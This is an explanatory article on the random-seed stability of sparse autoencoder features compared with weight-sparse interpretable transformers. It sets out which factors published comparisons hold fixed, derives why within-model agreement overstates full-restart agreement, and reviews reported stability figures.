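# What Is Held Fixed When Comparing the Seed Stability of Sparse Autoencoders and Interpretable Architectures

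## Two sources of readable features, and what a random seed changes

Large language models compute with long lists of numbers that mean little to people. Interpretability researchers try to restate those computations in parts that a person can understand, commonly in one of two ways. They can train a second, smaller network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to break a finished model's internal numbers into readable parts. Or they can train a new language model, called an interpretable architecture, under constraints meant to make its own parts readable. Both kinds of training start from random choices, which are set by a number called the random seed. Seed stability is how far the readable parts from one training run reappear in another run that differs only in its seed.

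*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) reports that two SAEs trained with different seeds on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small open language model, shared 42% of their features. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (Sheng and Fu, 2026) studies interpretable models trained with three seeds each to predict the next step in short formal proofs. For the models in which three quarters of the weights (the learned numbers that connect a model's parts) are zero, pairs from different seeds had an average overlap of 0.55. The two studies trained different kinds of models on different data, so the higher second figure doesn't by itself show that the interpretable models are more stable.

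Sheng and Fu's score can't be compared directly with Paulo and Belrose's 42%. Sheng and Fu took the ten highest-scoring groups of connections in each model and computed a Jaccard index, which is the number of items two lists share divided by the number of distinct items across both. Two lists of ten with seven items in common score 7/13, or about 0.54. On the same formula, Paulo and Belrose's 42% would be about 0.27. Their figure also measures overlap between dictionary entries rather than groups of connections.

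A common measure could fix all of that, but the two results would still differ in a more basic way, because Sheng and Fu's includes variation from training the model itself and Paulo and Belrose's does not. Paulo and Belrose compare two SAEs trained on the same model, whose weights did not change between runs. In each of Sheng and Fu's comparisons, both models are newly trained.

### How a sparse autoencoder describes a model

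A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model represents each token as a list of numbers called an activation, which has 768 entries in Pythia 160M. Interpreting the entries one at a time mostly fails because a single entry or neuron tends to respond in unrelated contexts. A common explanation, called superposition, is that the model represents more concepts than it has entries by giving each concept a direction across many entries.

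An SAE is an attempt to recover those directions. Its encoder turns an activation $x$ into a much longer list $f$, the sparse code, in which nearly every entry is zero. Its decoder turns $f$ back into an approximation of $x$. In Paulo and Belrose's version:

$$f = \mathrm{TopK}(Ex + e), \qquad \hat{x} = Df + d$$

$E$ and $D$ are matrices, $e$ and $d$ are lists of offsets, and training adjusts all four to make the squared error $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2$ small. Ignoring $d$, we have $x \approx D \cdot f$, which is a sum of the columns of $D$, each scaled by one entry of $f$. Since only a few entries of $f$ are nonzero, the SAE approximates each activation as a short sum, say 3.1 times column 40 plus 0.8 times column 977.

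The columns of $D$ are the entries of the dictionary, and the SAEs behind the 42% figure had 32,768 of them. In an SAE, a feature is one of these entries. (Paulo and Belrose call the entry a "latent" and reserve "feature" for the concept it may stand for.) One entry in their SAEs responded to adverbs of frequency such as "often" and "sometimes".

TopK keeps the $k$ largest entries of $Ex + e$ and sets the rest to zero, so $k$ caps the number of active features on any token. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for instance, compares SAEs with $k$ at 64, 128 and 256. The older recipe uses ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, and gets its sparsity from an L1 penalty. Training then minimises

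$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i|$$

where a larger $\lambda$ buys fewer active features at the price of a worse reconstruction. The number of active features now varies from token to token, and the penalty also shrinks the entries that survive. Left alone, the formula has a loophole: halving an entry of $f$ while doubling the matching column of $D$ lowers the penalty and leaves $\hat{x}$ as it was. Standard training closes it by holding every column of $D$ at length one. Anyone quoting a stability figure should name the recipe, because Paulo and Belrose found ReLU SAEs with the L1 penalty more stable across seeds than TopK SAEs.

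Neither recipe changes the base model, the language model whose activations the SAE decomposes. Paulo and Belrose eventually trained nine SAEs on identical activations from the same layer of Pythia 160M, but the SAEs still differed. In the preprint of the same paper, Paulo and Belrose (2025) attribute this to the training objective, which has many local optima (solutions that no small adjustment improves), so different starting weights lead to different solutions. They add that one might have expected more overlap between these solutions.

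### A model whose own parts are the features

An interpretable architecture needs no second network. The running example here is the weight-sparse transformer, introduced in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025). In an ordinary transformer, the standard design for language models, almost every part connects to almost every other. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes the result as "a dense web of connections that no human can easily decipher". Gao and colleagues trained their models on Python code with most weights forced to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero.

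Their clearest example is closing a string in Python, which must end with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. An early layer writes one signal that is positive on any opening quotation mark and another that is positive on a double mark and negative on a single one. A later attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, uses the first signal to find the opening mark. It then copies the second signal to the end of the string, where the model predicts the matching mark. The mechanism uses 12 parts and 9 connections.

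Those parts are neurons and channels, a channel being one entry in a list of numbers that the model passes along. They can serve as features because the constraint gives each of them a special status. In a dense model, one could rotate the coordinates of the main activation vector, adjust the weight matrices to compensate, and get much the same model with different channels. In a weight-sparse model, that rotation would make the zero weights nonzero. Each neuron can also reach only a few channels, so it is hard to spread one concept over many of them. *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a post from the same project, accordingly treats the sparse model's neurons and channels as its features.

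Gao and colleagues report that on harder tasks, concepts are still spread across several parts, which also do other jobs. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be interpreted individually, far more than in ordinary dense models. The contrast with ordinary models may be less sharp than it looks, though, because Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the neurons of ordinary language models are already as sparse a set of features as an SAE provides.

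One can also choose whether to count every neuron and channel in the finished model or only those that survive an extraction step, such as pruning the model down to the circuit for one task. Sheng and Fu's 0.55 comes from extracted circuits. Extraction has problems of its own. *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* replicates Gao and colleagues' main results but also presents evidence that the pruned circuits do not reflect what the model computes.

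With either option, a second set of features requires a second model. Gao and colleagues have to train theirs from scratch, which takes 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as training a dense model of similar ability. An SAE researcher can instead train another SAE on the same frozen model.

### What the seed controls

A computer generates "random" numbers from a formula, and the seed is the formula's starting value. The same seed gives the same sequence. *Quantifying Inherent Randomness in Machine Learning Algorithms* (2022) explains that this makes training reproducible if everything else in the environment stays the same.

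Training uses this sequence in several places. It sets the initial weights, which *We need to talk about random seeds* (2022) describes as determining where in the space of possible models the search begins. It usually also sets the order in which training examples reach the network (the data order). If training uses dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units at each step to prevent overfitting, the seed determines which units are switched off. Many large language models are trained without dropout.

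A model seed is the set of such choices used to train a language model, and an SAE seed is the set used to train an SAE on a fixed base model. Papers differ in which of these choices a new seed changes. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) assembled ten training runs for each of five small Pythia models, and each new seed changed both the initial weights and the data order. They prefer the term "batch composition" for the latter because their software shuffles documents before packing them into training sequences, so a new seed produces new sequences instead of reordering the old ones. Paulo and Belrose varied only the initial weights of their SAEs, which all saw the same data in the same order.

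Graphics processors (GPUs) introduce another source of variation, which a seed cannot control. A GPU carries out many additions at once, the order in which they finish can vary, and rounding makes the total depend slightly on that order. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, measured a difference of 0.003% in the output of one such operation. They could switch the effect off, which reduced speed by roughly 15%, but they could not control it with a seed. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) reports that repeated runs on an ordinary processor gave identical predictions once all the randomness in training was removed, but that on a GPU, with everything else constant, the weights diverged within 100 steps. Many researchers accept this variation. The toolkit in *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus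 Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (2026) seeds every random draw but does not force the GPU to run deterministically, so a rerun with the same seeds need not give exactly the same weights.

In experiments by Summers and Dinneen, such tiny differences made trained models disagree about as often as different initial weights did. They trained 100 image classifiers for each source of randomness, varying that source and fixing the rest. Pairs of models that differed only in their initial weights disagreed on 10.7% of test images. The figure was 10.6% when only the data order varied, 10.5% when only the GPU effect varied, and 10.7% when everything varied at once. Changing a single weight by the smallest amount the computer can represent produced roughly as much variability.

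So the effects of these sources are not additive. Any one of them is enough to change the outcome of training, and fixing one while another varies may remove very little of the spread. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) finds the same for long training runs, where the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.158% when only the initial weights varied and 0.160% when everything did. In short runs, fixing everything except the initial weights made more difference, cutting the variance by 26%. All these numbers describe the predictions of classifiers, so a separate experiment is needed to tell whether data order matters as little for the features of an SAE.

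### Why features need pairing first

Even if two runs found exactly the same features, comparing them entry by entry would be meaningless, because the order of the entries is arbitrary. Paulo and Belrose illustrate this with a shuffled copy of an SAE. Permuting the rows of $E$ and rearranging the columns of $D$ to match produces a copy that computes the same function with the same features, although its matrices look quite different. The order of neurons and channels is also arbitrary. In Gao and colleagues' model, the signal that detects quotation marks is in channel 985, but a retrained model could have the same detector in any other channel.

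Matching solves this by pairing each feature of one run with its closest counterpart in the other. For SAEs, "closest" usually means the highest cosine similarity between dictionary directions, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Paulo and Belrose pair features one-to-one using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the pairing with the highest total similarity. A simpler rule gives every feature its nearest neighbour, even if several features share the same one. Both rules give the shuffled copy a perfect score. EleutherAI, the research group behind the SAE experiments, reports that one-to-one pairing of two dictionaries of 131,000 entries took eight hours and more than 300 gigabytes of memory.

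One-to-one matching gives every feature a partner, however poor the match. The feature for adverbs of frequency was matched to one in the second SAE with a similarity of 0.97, but a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases was matched, with a similarity of only 0.10, to one that responded to stray characters inside longer words. Counting shared features therefore requires a rule for which pairs to include. Paulo and Belrose require a similarity of at least 0.7, and the encoder and decoder must give the same partner. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports both this strict count and a looser one, which includes every feature that has any neighbour above 0.7.

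Directions can be compared here because both dictionaries use the activation space of the same model. Two retrained models don't share an activation space, so a direction in one doesn't automatically mean anything in the other. Their features have to be compared in some other way, such as by which texts activate them.

The Supreme Court feature illustrates why people want stability. It was readable, in that a language model given a one-line explanation of it could predict which texts would activate it about 87% of the time, yet the second run had no counterpart. Some researchers have hoped to use SAEs to list every feature in a model and then check the list for safety properties, such as that the model never lies. If the list changes with the SAE seed while the model stays the same, it is hard to call the listed features the model's own. *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching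 and a Hypothesis on Position* raises the concern that some of them may owe more to the SAE's training data than to the model.

But unstable features are not necessarily noise. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that the features that fail to recur concentrate in regions of activation space that do recur. Different runs seem to divide the same region in different ways.

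An interpretable architecture's neurons are part of the model itself, so getting different neurons from another seed does not make a description of the first model false. Low stability would instead mean that the description covers only that model, and that a researcher who retrains it would have to interpret the new neurons from scratch.

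## Choosing the stability question, and how a frozen model biases the answer

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, recommends that anyone evaluating an SAE report how stable its features are across SAE seeds. An interpretable architecture has no SAE seed, so "stability across seeds" measures different things for the two methods.

### Three averages

Write $F(m,s)$ for the features of an SAE with SAE seed $s$ on a base model with model seed $m$, and $G(m)$ for the features of an interpretable model with model seed $m$. Let $\mathrm{sim}$ be a similarity score that equals 1 for two identical sets of features. $E$ stands for the average over random seeds, and a prime marks a second, independent draw. Then

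$$W = E[\mathrm{sim}(F(m,s),\,F(m,s'))]$$
$$B = E[\mathrm{sim}(F(m,s),\,F(m',s'))]$$
$$A = E[\mathrm{sim}(G(m),\,G(m'))]$$

Within-model agreement (W) compares two SAEs trained on the same base model. Across-model agreement (B) compares two SAEs trained on base models with different seeds. Architecture agreement (A) compares two interpretable models with different seeds.

Paulo and Belrose's 42% is an estimate of W from a single base model, and Sheng and Fu's 0.55 is an estimate of A. People usually compare W with A because these are the figures they tend to have. The matched comparison is B with A, where both methods start over from untrained weights.

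B involves two random steps (training the base model, then training the SAE), while A may involve only one. Counting both of B's steps is fair because anyone who starts over with the SAE method has to take both.

### Why W cannot be smaller than B

For one family of similarity scores, the direction of the bias can be derived algebraically. Suppose that some rule maps the set of features from base model $m$ and SAE seed $s$ to a unit vector $\varphi(m,s)$, and that the similarity of two sets is the inner product of their vectors. Let $\mu_m$ be the average of $\varphi(m,s)$ over SAE seeds for base model $m$.

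Take two SAEs on the same base model. Their seeds are independent, so averaging the inner product over both seeds gives $\langle \mu_m, \mu_m \rangle$, which is the squared length of $\mu_m$. Averaging over base models then gives

$$W = E\|\mu_m\|^2$$

For two SAEs on different base models, the same step gives $\langle \mu_m, \mu_{m'} \rangle$. The two model seeds are independent as well, so each side can be averaged separately:

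$$B = \langle E\mu_m,\, E\mu_{m'} \rangle = \|E\mu_m\|^2$$

Subtracting one from the other leaves

$$W - B = E\|\mu_m\|^2 - \|E\mu_m\|^2 = E\|\mu_m - E\mu_m\|^2 \ge 0$$

This is the rule that a variance equals the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean, applied to lists instead of single numbers. The right-hand side is the between-model variance, which measures how much retraining the base model changes the typical SAE result. An average of squares cannot be negative, so W is at least as large as B. They are equal only if retraining the base model does not change the typical result.

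Since every $\varphi$ has length one, the total disagreement after a full restart also splits into two parts:

$$1 - B = (1 - W) + (W - B)$$

The SAE seed accounts for $1 - W$ and the base model for $W - B$. An experiment on a frozen model measures only $1 - W$.

The result depends on two conditions. The first is that W is an average over base models. For any single model, $\|\mu_m\|^2$ can fall below B if SAEs are unusually unstable on that model, so the guarantee does not apply to a figure from one frozen model.

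The other condition is that SAEs on different base models have independent SAE seeds. Reusing one SAE seed gives all the SAEs the same starting weights, which can make their results look alike for reasons unrelated to the base models, and B can then exceed W. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, started from the same seed. They suspect that another group's success in matching features between adjacent layers depended on that shared seed.

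A widely used score that meets the inner-product requirement is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced for comparing neural networks. To apply it to features, run the same $n$ texts through both models. For each model, fill an $n \times n$ table with the dot products between its feature activations on every pair of texts, and centre the table so that its rows and columns average zero. Calling the two centred tables $\tilde K$ and $\tilde L$, the score is

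$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\langle \tilde K, \tilde L \rangle}{\|\tilde K\|\,\|\tilde L\|}$$

Here $\varphi$ is the centred table scaled to length one, so the inequality holds exactly for any fixed set of texts. The table's entries refer to texts, so CKA needs neither matching nor a shared activation space. Rotating the features does not change the score, so a high CKA is not evidence that individual features recur.

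### Best-match scores carry no such guarantee

Most SAE studies match features first and then average the similarity of the pairs. *Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025), for example, pairs two dictionaries with the Hungarian algorithm and reports the average cosine similarity, ignoring its sign. The proof above does not cover these scores. *The optimal assignment kernel is not positive definite* (Vert, 2008) proves that the total similarity under the best one-to-one pairing is not always an inner product. Its counterexample uses pairs of corners of a square. The best-match scores between those pairs imply distances that no set of points can have, in a space of any dimension.

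The same square also gives a case where W is smaller than B. Suppose four directions, numbered 1 to 4 around the square, have a cosine similarity of 0.5 between neighbours and 0.25 between opposite corners, which is possible in four-dimensional space. Each SAE has a dictionary of two entries. On the first base model, each SAE seed gives a random side of the square: {1,2}, {2,3}, {3,4} or {4,1}. On the second, each seed gives a random diagonal: {1,3} or {2,4}.

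Two runs on the first model have an average best-match score of 0.69, and two runs on the second have 0.75, so W is about 0.72. Across the two models, every side shares one corner with every diagonal, and the remaining corners are neighbours. The score is therefore always (1 + 0.5)/2, so B is 0.75, which means that SAEs trained on different models agree better, on average, than SAEs trained on the same model.

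The example is contrived and the gap is small. *On Valid Optimal Assignment Kernels and Applications to Graph Classification* (Kriege, Giscard and Wilson, 2016) shows that such cases cannot occur when the similarities between individual items fit a hierarchy. The simplest instance is a score that treats two features as either identical or unrelated, so that the best match counts the items in common. Cosine similarities need not fit a hierarchy. A cut-off at 0.7 doesn't fix this, because one feature can have a similarity above 0.7 to two others that are dissimilar to each other. The nearest-neighbour rule is even further from an inner product, since its score can change when the two SAEs are swapped.

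W should still exceed B under a best-match score, because SAEs on the same base model learn from the same activations. This needs to be tested by varying both seeds. The test also needs a score that works across activation spaces, since raw cosine similarity would make B low even for two models that had learned the same features.

### A verdict that flips

The following numbers are invented. Suppose a study uses the same inner-product score for both methods and finds W = 0.55 for SAEs trained on one frozen base model and A = 0.45 for an interpretable architecture. The SAE features appear more stable by 0.10. If someone then trains more base models with new seeds, trains SAEs on them, and finds B = 0.35, the interpretable architecture is ahead by 0.10. The ranking reverses because the first comparison kept the base model fixed for the SAEs, which raised their score by W − B = 0.20.

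In this example, SAEs fall 0.65 short of perfect agreement after a full restart. The SAE seed contributes 0.45 of that and the base model 0.20. Freezing the base model therefore leaves out a bit less than a third of the disagreement.

The verdict flips whenever A lies between B and W. It cannot flip if A is above W, because B is no larger than W. Had A been 0.60, for example, the interpretable architecture would have won against both 0.55 and any possible B. So a comparison of W with A is weak evidence when it favours SAEs and good evidence when it favours the interpretable architecture, provided that W is an average over base models. A lead for SAEs is meaningful only if it is larger than W − B, which a study cannot estimate without training a second base model.

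### Freezing the model on both sides

Freezing the interpretable model too produces a worse bias in the opposite direction. The features of a weight-sparse transformer are its own neurons and channels, so reading them off the same model twice gives the same list. The comparison is then between $G(m)$ and $G(m)$, which makes the score 1 by construction. In the invented example, the SAEs would score 0.55 and the interpretable model 1.

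The score of 1 does not depend on the architecture being interpretable. The neurons of an ordinary dense transformer would also score 1, although most of them are hard to interpret, and so would the neurons of an untrained network with random weights.

The exception is a description that depends on a random extraction step. Gao and colleagues find the circuit for a task by giving every neuron and channel a mask that either keeps it or replaces its activation with its average value. They then train the masks to keep both the task error and the circuit size small. If that training uses random starting values or random batches of examples, a second extraction from the same model can keep different parts. Gao and colleagues also removed leftover parts by hand, as part of the roughly one researcher-day they spent on each circuit they interpreted closely, and another researcher might have removed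 different parts.

If $r$ is the extraction seed, the features become $G(m,r)$, and the agreement between $G(m,r)$ and $G(m,r')$ can fall below 1. It is fair to compare this agreement with W, because both measure how repeatable a description of one finished model is. Researchers who report A for extracted circuits should also vary $r$ between the two models, so that A includes two random steps, as B does.

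### Is it legitimate to freeze the model?

Whether freezing the model counts as a bias depends on what one wants to learn. *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky et al., 2021) distinguishes a model as an artifact (one particular set of trained weights) from the procedure that produced it, which includes the architecture, the training data and the way of choosing initial weights.

The argument for freezing the model is that an SAE describes one particular model. Suppose an auditor wants a list of the features in a model that a company is about to release. The features of a sibling model trained from another seed are irrelevant to the audit, but the auditor does need to know whether a second SAE trained on the same model would have given a different list. Song and colleagues accordingly define consistency as convergence across independent SAE runs on the same data and model architecture, and their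 reasons are practical. If the dictionary changes with every run, other researchers cannot reproduce a finding about one feature, and thousands of features have to be labelled again for each new SAE. Researchers who try to steer a model with a feature, or to make it unlearn something, also assume that the feature is well defined.

A stronger argument is that two base models with different seeds may represent things differently. If they do, accurate SAEs should find different features in each, which will make B low. On this view, W − B reflects a difference between the base models and shouldn't be counted against the SAEs.

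The argument fails for claims about how language models in general represent things. Those claims are about the training procedure, and one trained model is only a single sample of what it produces. Sellam and colleagues retrained BERT, an early and heavily studied language model from Google, 25 times with different initial weights and data orders. The published BERT did better than all 25 at recognising duplicate questions but worse than they did on reading comprehension. Someone who studied only the published weights would have misjudged what the procedure usually produces, though Sellam and colleagues note that small differences in their training set-up may explain part of the gap.

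The universality hypothesis, which holds that different models converge on similar representations of concepts, is a claim of this kind. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, test a version of it by training or downloading SAEs for pairs of different models. They pair features that activate on the same tokens and check whether the paired features are arranged in similar ways, using scores that ignore rotation. Their models differ in size or generation as well as in seed, so the test is broader than B. W could not replace it, because the SAEs trained on each base model could agree perfectly with one another (W = 1) even if no two base models shared any features.

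Other researchers might refuse to rank the two methods. W measures whether another analyst would describe this model in the same way, and A measures whether another training run would produce a model with the same description. A high score on one doesn't make up for a low score on the other. Experimental design also gives some support for refusing. Sellam and colleagues call a design paired when the two things being compared start from the same trained weights, and unpaired when different architectures make that impossible. A comparison between an ordinary transformer and a weight-sparse one is unpaired, so no single frozen model can be used for both.

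This objection to comparing W with A seems right, but it goes too far if it also rules out comparing B with A. A laboratory might be deciding whether to train an ordinary model and attach SAEs or to train a readable model from the start. It may want to know which option would let it reuse its labels after the next training run, and comparing B with A answers that question. However, Gao and colleagues think their weight-sparse models are unlikely ever to reach the capabilities of the best models, which could easily matter more to the laboratory than stability.

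A measure comparable to W is also possible for interpretable models. Gao and colleagues report preliminary results from training a weight-sparse model alongside a finished dense model, with small translation layers ("bridges") that convert each model's activations into the other's. The sparse model then serves as a readable stand-in for the dense one. One could train several stand-ins for the same frozen dense model, with different seeds, and measure their agreement. Both this number and W would then measure agreement between accounts of a single frozen model, so freezing would favour neither side.

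### Canonical features

Some of the interest in SAE stability comes from the hope that SAEs might find a model's own basic units. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) defines a set of features as canonical if it is unique, with no variant versions; complete, with no missing feature that the description needs; and atomic, with no feature that breaks down into smaller ones.

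Stability is necessary for finding such a set. If an SAE recipe reliably finds a model's canonical set, every SAE seed must return the same features in some order, so W for that model must be 1. A lower W shows only that the recipe doesn't reliably find a canonical set, which might still exist. Song and colleagues also treat consistency between runs as a prerequisite, to be established before considering completeness or atomicity.

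A stable method can return the same wrong answer every time. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds perpendicular directions along which the data vary most, uses no random seed in its standard form, so repeating it on the same activations gives the same directions. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) compared PCA directions fitted to different datasets for one model. At most 15% matched, with a median of 1%, while SAEs trained on different datasets shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. PCA would beat any SAE on seed stability, even though most of its directions are specific to the dataset.

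Leask and colleagues' results with their own SAEs support the same point. They trained SAEs on frozen models, mainly GPT-2 Small, and varied the dictionary size from 768 to 98,304 entries. Between SAEs of the same size, 94% of features had a counterpart with a cosine similarity above 0.7, which is close to what uniqueness would require, but the features still failed the other two tests.

To test completeness, Leask and colleagues inserted features from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Many of these features improved the reconstruction. If they had only been finer versions of features the smaller SAE already had, they would have been redundant and made the reconstruction worse. For instance, the SAE with 1,536 entries had a feature for the phrase "make sure", and the SAE with 768 entries had nothing like it. Adding all the features without a close counterpart cut the smaller SAE's reconstruction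 error by almost 10%.

To test atomicity, they trained a second SAE on the dictionary directions of a first SAE with 49,152 entries. This "meta-SAE" approximated each direction as a sum of about four simpler ones. For example, it split a feature for Albert Einstein into directions for scientists, Germany and famous people, among others. Given explanations of the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the features are not simply the sums of these parts.

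Leask and colleagues attribute non-atomic features to the sparsity penalty. In their example, a model represents three colours and three shapes. Six features would be enough, with two active for a blue square. A larger SAE can instead learn one feature for each of the nine combinations, and the penalty favours this because only one feature is active at a time. Every seed could learn the same nine features, which would give W = 1, even though each one combines a colour with a shape and so is not atomic.

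Whether this rules out canonical features is in dispute, and Leask and colleagues themselves are unsure whether canonical units exist. Peng and colleagues assume that a model's activations are exact sums of a few directions from a large fixed dictionary. They prove that if features occur in rich enough combinations, this dictionary is unique in the sense that no other exact description uses fewer active features, and any smaller dictionary must sometimes use at least twice as many. Larger SAEs should then recover more of the dictionary, starting with the most common features. An SAE that misses features would be too small, and the gaps would not be evidence against the existence of a complete set.

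Peng and colleagues' experiments on two text-embedding models fit the theory fairly well. About 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 entries had a match in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 entries. Some broad features vanished as the dictionary grew and came back when it grew further. This effect disappeared when they allowed the smaller SAEs more active features, which suggests that tight sparsity limits cause much of the splitting. Leask and colleagues used one sparsity penalty for all their GPT-2 SAEs, so their results don't rule out that explanation. The other 30% of the directions in Peng and colleagues' experiments did not persist, and the theory guarantees recovery only for features that are common enough relative to everything the dictionary leaves out.

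Part of a model may also have no unique set of directions to find. The recurring regions that Gerasimov and colleagues found may be an example, because the same pattern appeared in their synthetic data when some true features occupied a low-dimensional region instead of a single direction. In that case, W is below 1 even though nothing has gone wrong in training.

All of these arguments concern one model at a time. The dictionary in Peng and colleagues' theory belongs to a particular set of trained weights, and a retrained model could have a different one. So if features are canonical, W must be 1, but B can take any value. Only the further claim that all models share the same basic units requires B to be high.

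| Question | Quantity that answers it |
|---|---|
| Would another SAE find the same features in this particular model? | W, measured on that model |
| If we retrained the base model and the SAE, would the features come back? | B |
| If we retrained the interpretable model, would its features come back? | A |
| Which method's features survive a full restart better? | B against A |
| How much does freezing the base model flatter the SAEs? | W − B |
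| Would a second extraction from one finished interpretable model give the same circuit? | Agreement between $G(m,r)$ and $G(m,r')$, to compare with W |
| Are an SAE's features canonical? | W on that model must be 1, and the features must also pass tests of completeness and atomicity |

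## What published sparse autoencoder figures held fixed

Most published figures for the seed stability of SAEs estimate W, within-model agreement, on one frozen base model at a time. They still differ widely. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) reports that fewer than 4% of features matched between SAE seeds, while Leask and colleagues matched 94%. Both figures may be correct, because the two teams trained different kinds of SAE for different lengths of time and counted matches by different rules.

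To audit a figure, find out which of these things the two SAEs had in common:

- the base model, and the layer that supplied the activations
- the training text, and the order in which the SAEs saw it
- the SAEs' initial weights
- the width (the number of dictionary entries), the activation function and the number of active features per token
- the amount of training

In most seed studies, only the initial weights differ between runs, so the stability figures don't reflect the effect of anything else that could have varied. Width, sparsity and training length distort comparisons between papers, because runs within a study nearly always share them but different studies rarely do.

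### Same text, same order

Paulo and Belrose's 42% figure comes from two SAEs trained on the output of one feed-forward block in Pythia 160M. Both were trained on the first 8 billion tokens of the Pile, which was also Pythia's training data. The order of the text was the same, so the SAEs differed only in their initial weights.

The 42% also depends on Paulo and Belrose's strict rule, which requires the encoder and decoder pairings to agree on a partner and both show a similarity above 0.7. The average similarity is 0.72 where the two pairings agree and 0.33 where they disagree. Replacing the one-to-one pairing with a nearest-neighbour rule hardly changes the result.

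Training more SAEs recovers some of the missing features, but slowly. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in a typical one have no counterpart in any of the other eight. A curve that levels off above zero fits the decline in this share much better than one that falls to zero, which suggests that some features would remain unique no matter how many seeds were tried.

For an SAE with 131,000 entries trained on Llama 3 8B, a much larger model, the shared fraction is 30%. The dictionary is also four times as wide and the training text is different, so the drop from 42% can't be attributed to model size alone.

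Gerasimov and colleagues fixed the same things but trained far more SAEs, 96 in all, on layer 7 of GPT-2, with 16,384 entries, 64 active features per token and a billion training tokens. Each SAE drew its training batches at random from a store of activations, but the seed for these draws was the same in every run, so again only the initial weights differed.

With this many runs, they could measure how often each individual feature comes back. Take feature $i$ of one SAE, with decoder direction $d_i$, and check whether each of the other 95 SAEs has any feature within a cosine similarity of 0.7. The reappearance probability is the fraction that do:

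$$\hat p_i = \frac{1}{95}\sum_{r=1}^{95} \mathbf{1}\left\{\max_j \cos\left(d_i, d_j^{(r)}\right) \ge 0.7\right\}$$

They call a feature stable if $\hat p_i$ is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. By these definitions, about 52% of the features are stable and 10% are unstable. (Another table in the same paper gives 45% and 8% for what appears to be the same configuration, so differences of a few points between studies mean little.)

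Neither of these percentages is comparable with the 42%. The closest equivalent is the average of $\hat p_i$, about 0.75, which estimates the share of one SAE's features that a second SAE would match. It is looser than Paulo and Belrose's measure because it ignores the encoder. The same 96 dictionaries can therefore give 75%, 52% or 10%, depending on what is counted.

Whether a feature counts as stable also depends on the number of seeds. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* uses three seeds for most of its results and calls a feature stable if it has a match in both of the other runs. A feature with a reappearance probability of 0.8 would pass that test 64% of the time. With 95 comparisons, the same feature would need at least 91 matches but would average only 76, so it would almost never pass.

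All three studies leave out variation from data order. *Neighbor Crowding* lists this as a limitation, because SAEs trained on the same data in the same order are probably easier to match, and its results don't show whether stability would persist if the order differed.

Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) did change the data in an older study, *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*. Their seed set both the initial weights and the text samples for training and evaluation. They trained ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty on GPT-2 small and plotted how close each feature was to its nearest neighbour in the other run. Ordinary SAEs learned similar features from both seeds. A variant trained only to preserve the base model's final predictions learned quite different features from each seed. When they also trained the variant to reproduce activations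 in later layers, it again learned similar features from both seeds.

Changing the seed altered more in Braun and colleagues' study than in Paulo and Belrose's, yet the features agreed better. This is some evidence that new text does not severely reduce agreement, at least for ReLU SAEs. It doesn't show that data order doesn't reduce agreement, because the activation function also differed and none of these studies varied the data order alone.

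### A mean of 0.80 and a shared fraction of 50%

Some studies report an average similarity instead of a count. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, the conference version of their position paper, call theirs the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC). For two dictionaries of $n$ entries each,

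$$\mathrm{PW\text{-}MCC} = \frac{1}{n}\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\cos\left(d_i, d'_{\pi(i)}\right)\right|$$

where $\pi$ ranges over all one-to-one pairings. Despite the name, it averages cosine similarities between decoder directions. For TopK SAEs, Song and colleagues report a value of about 0.80, which they present as evidence that high consistency is achievable. Their main experiment uses Pythia 160M, the model behind the 42%.

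A mean similarity of 0.80 is compatible with a low shared fraction. If half the pairs have a similarity of 0.95 and the other half have 0.65, the mean is 0.80, but only 50% of the pairs are above 0.7. If the two halves have similarities of 0.89 and 0.71, the mean is still 0.80, but the shared fraction is 100%.

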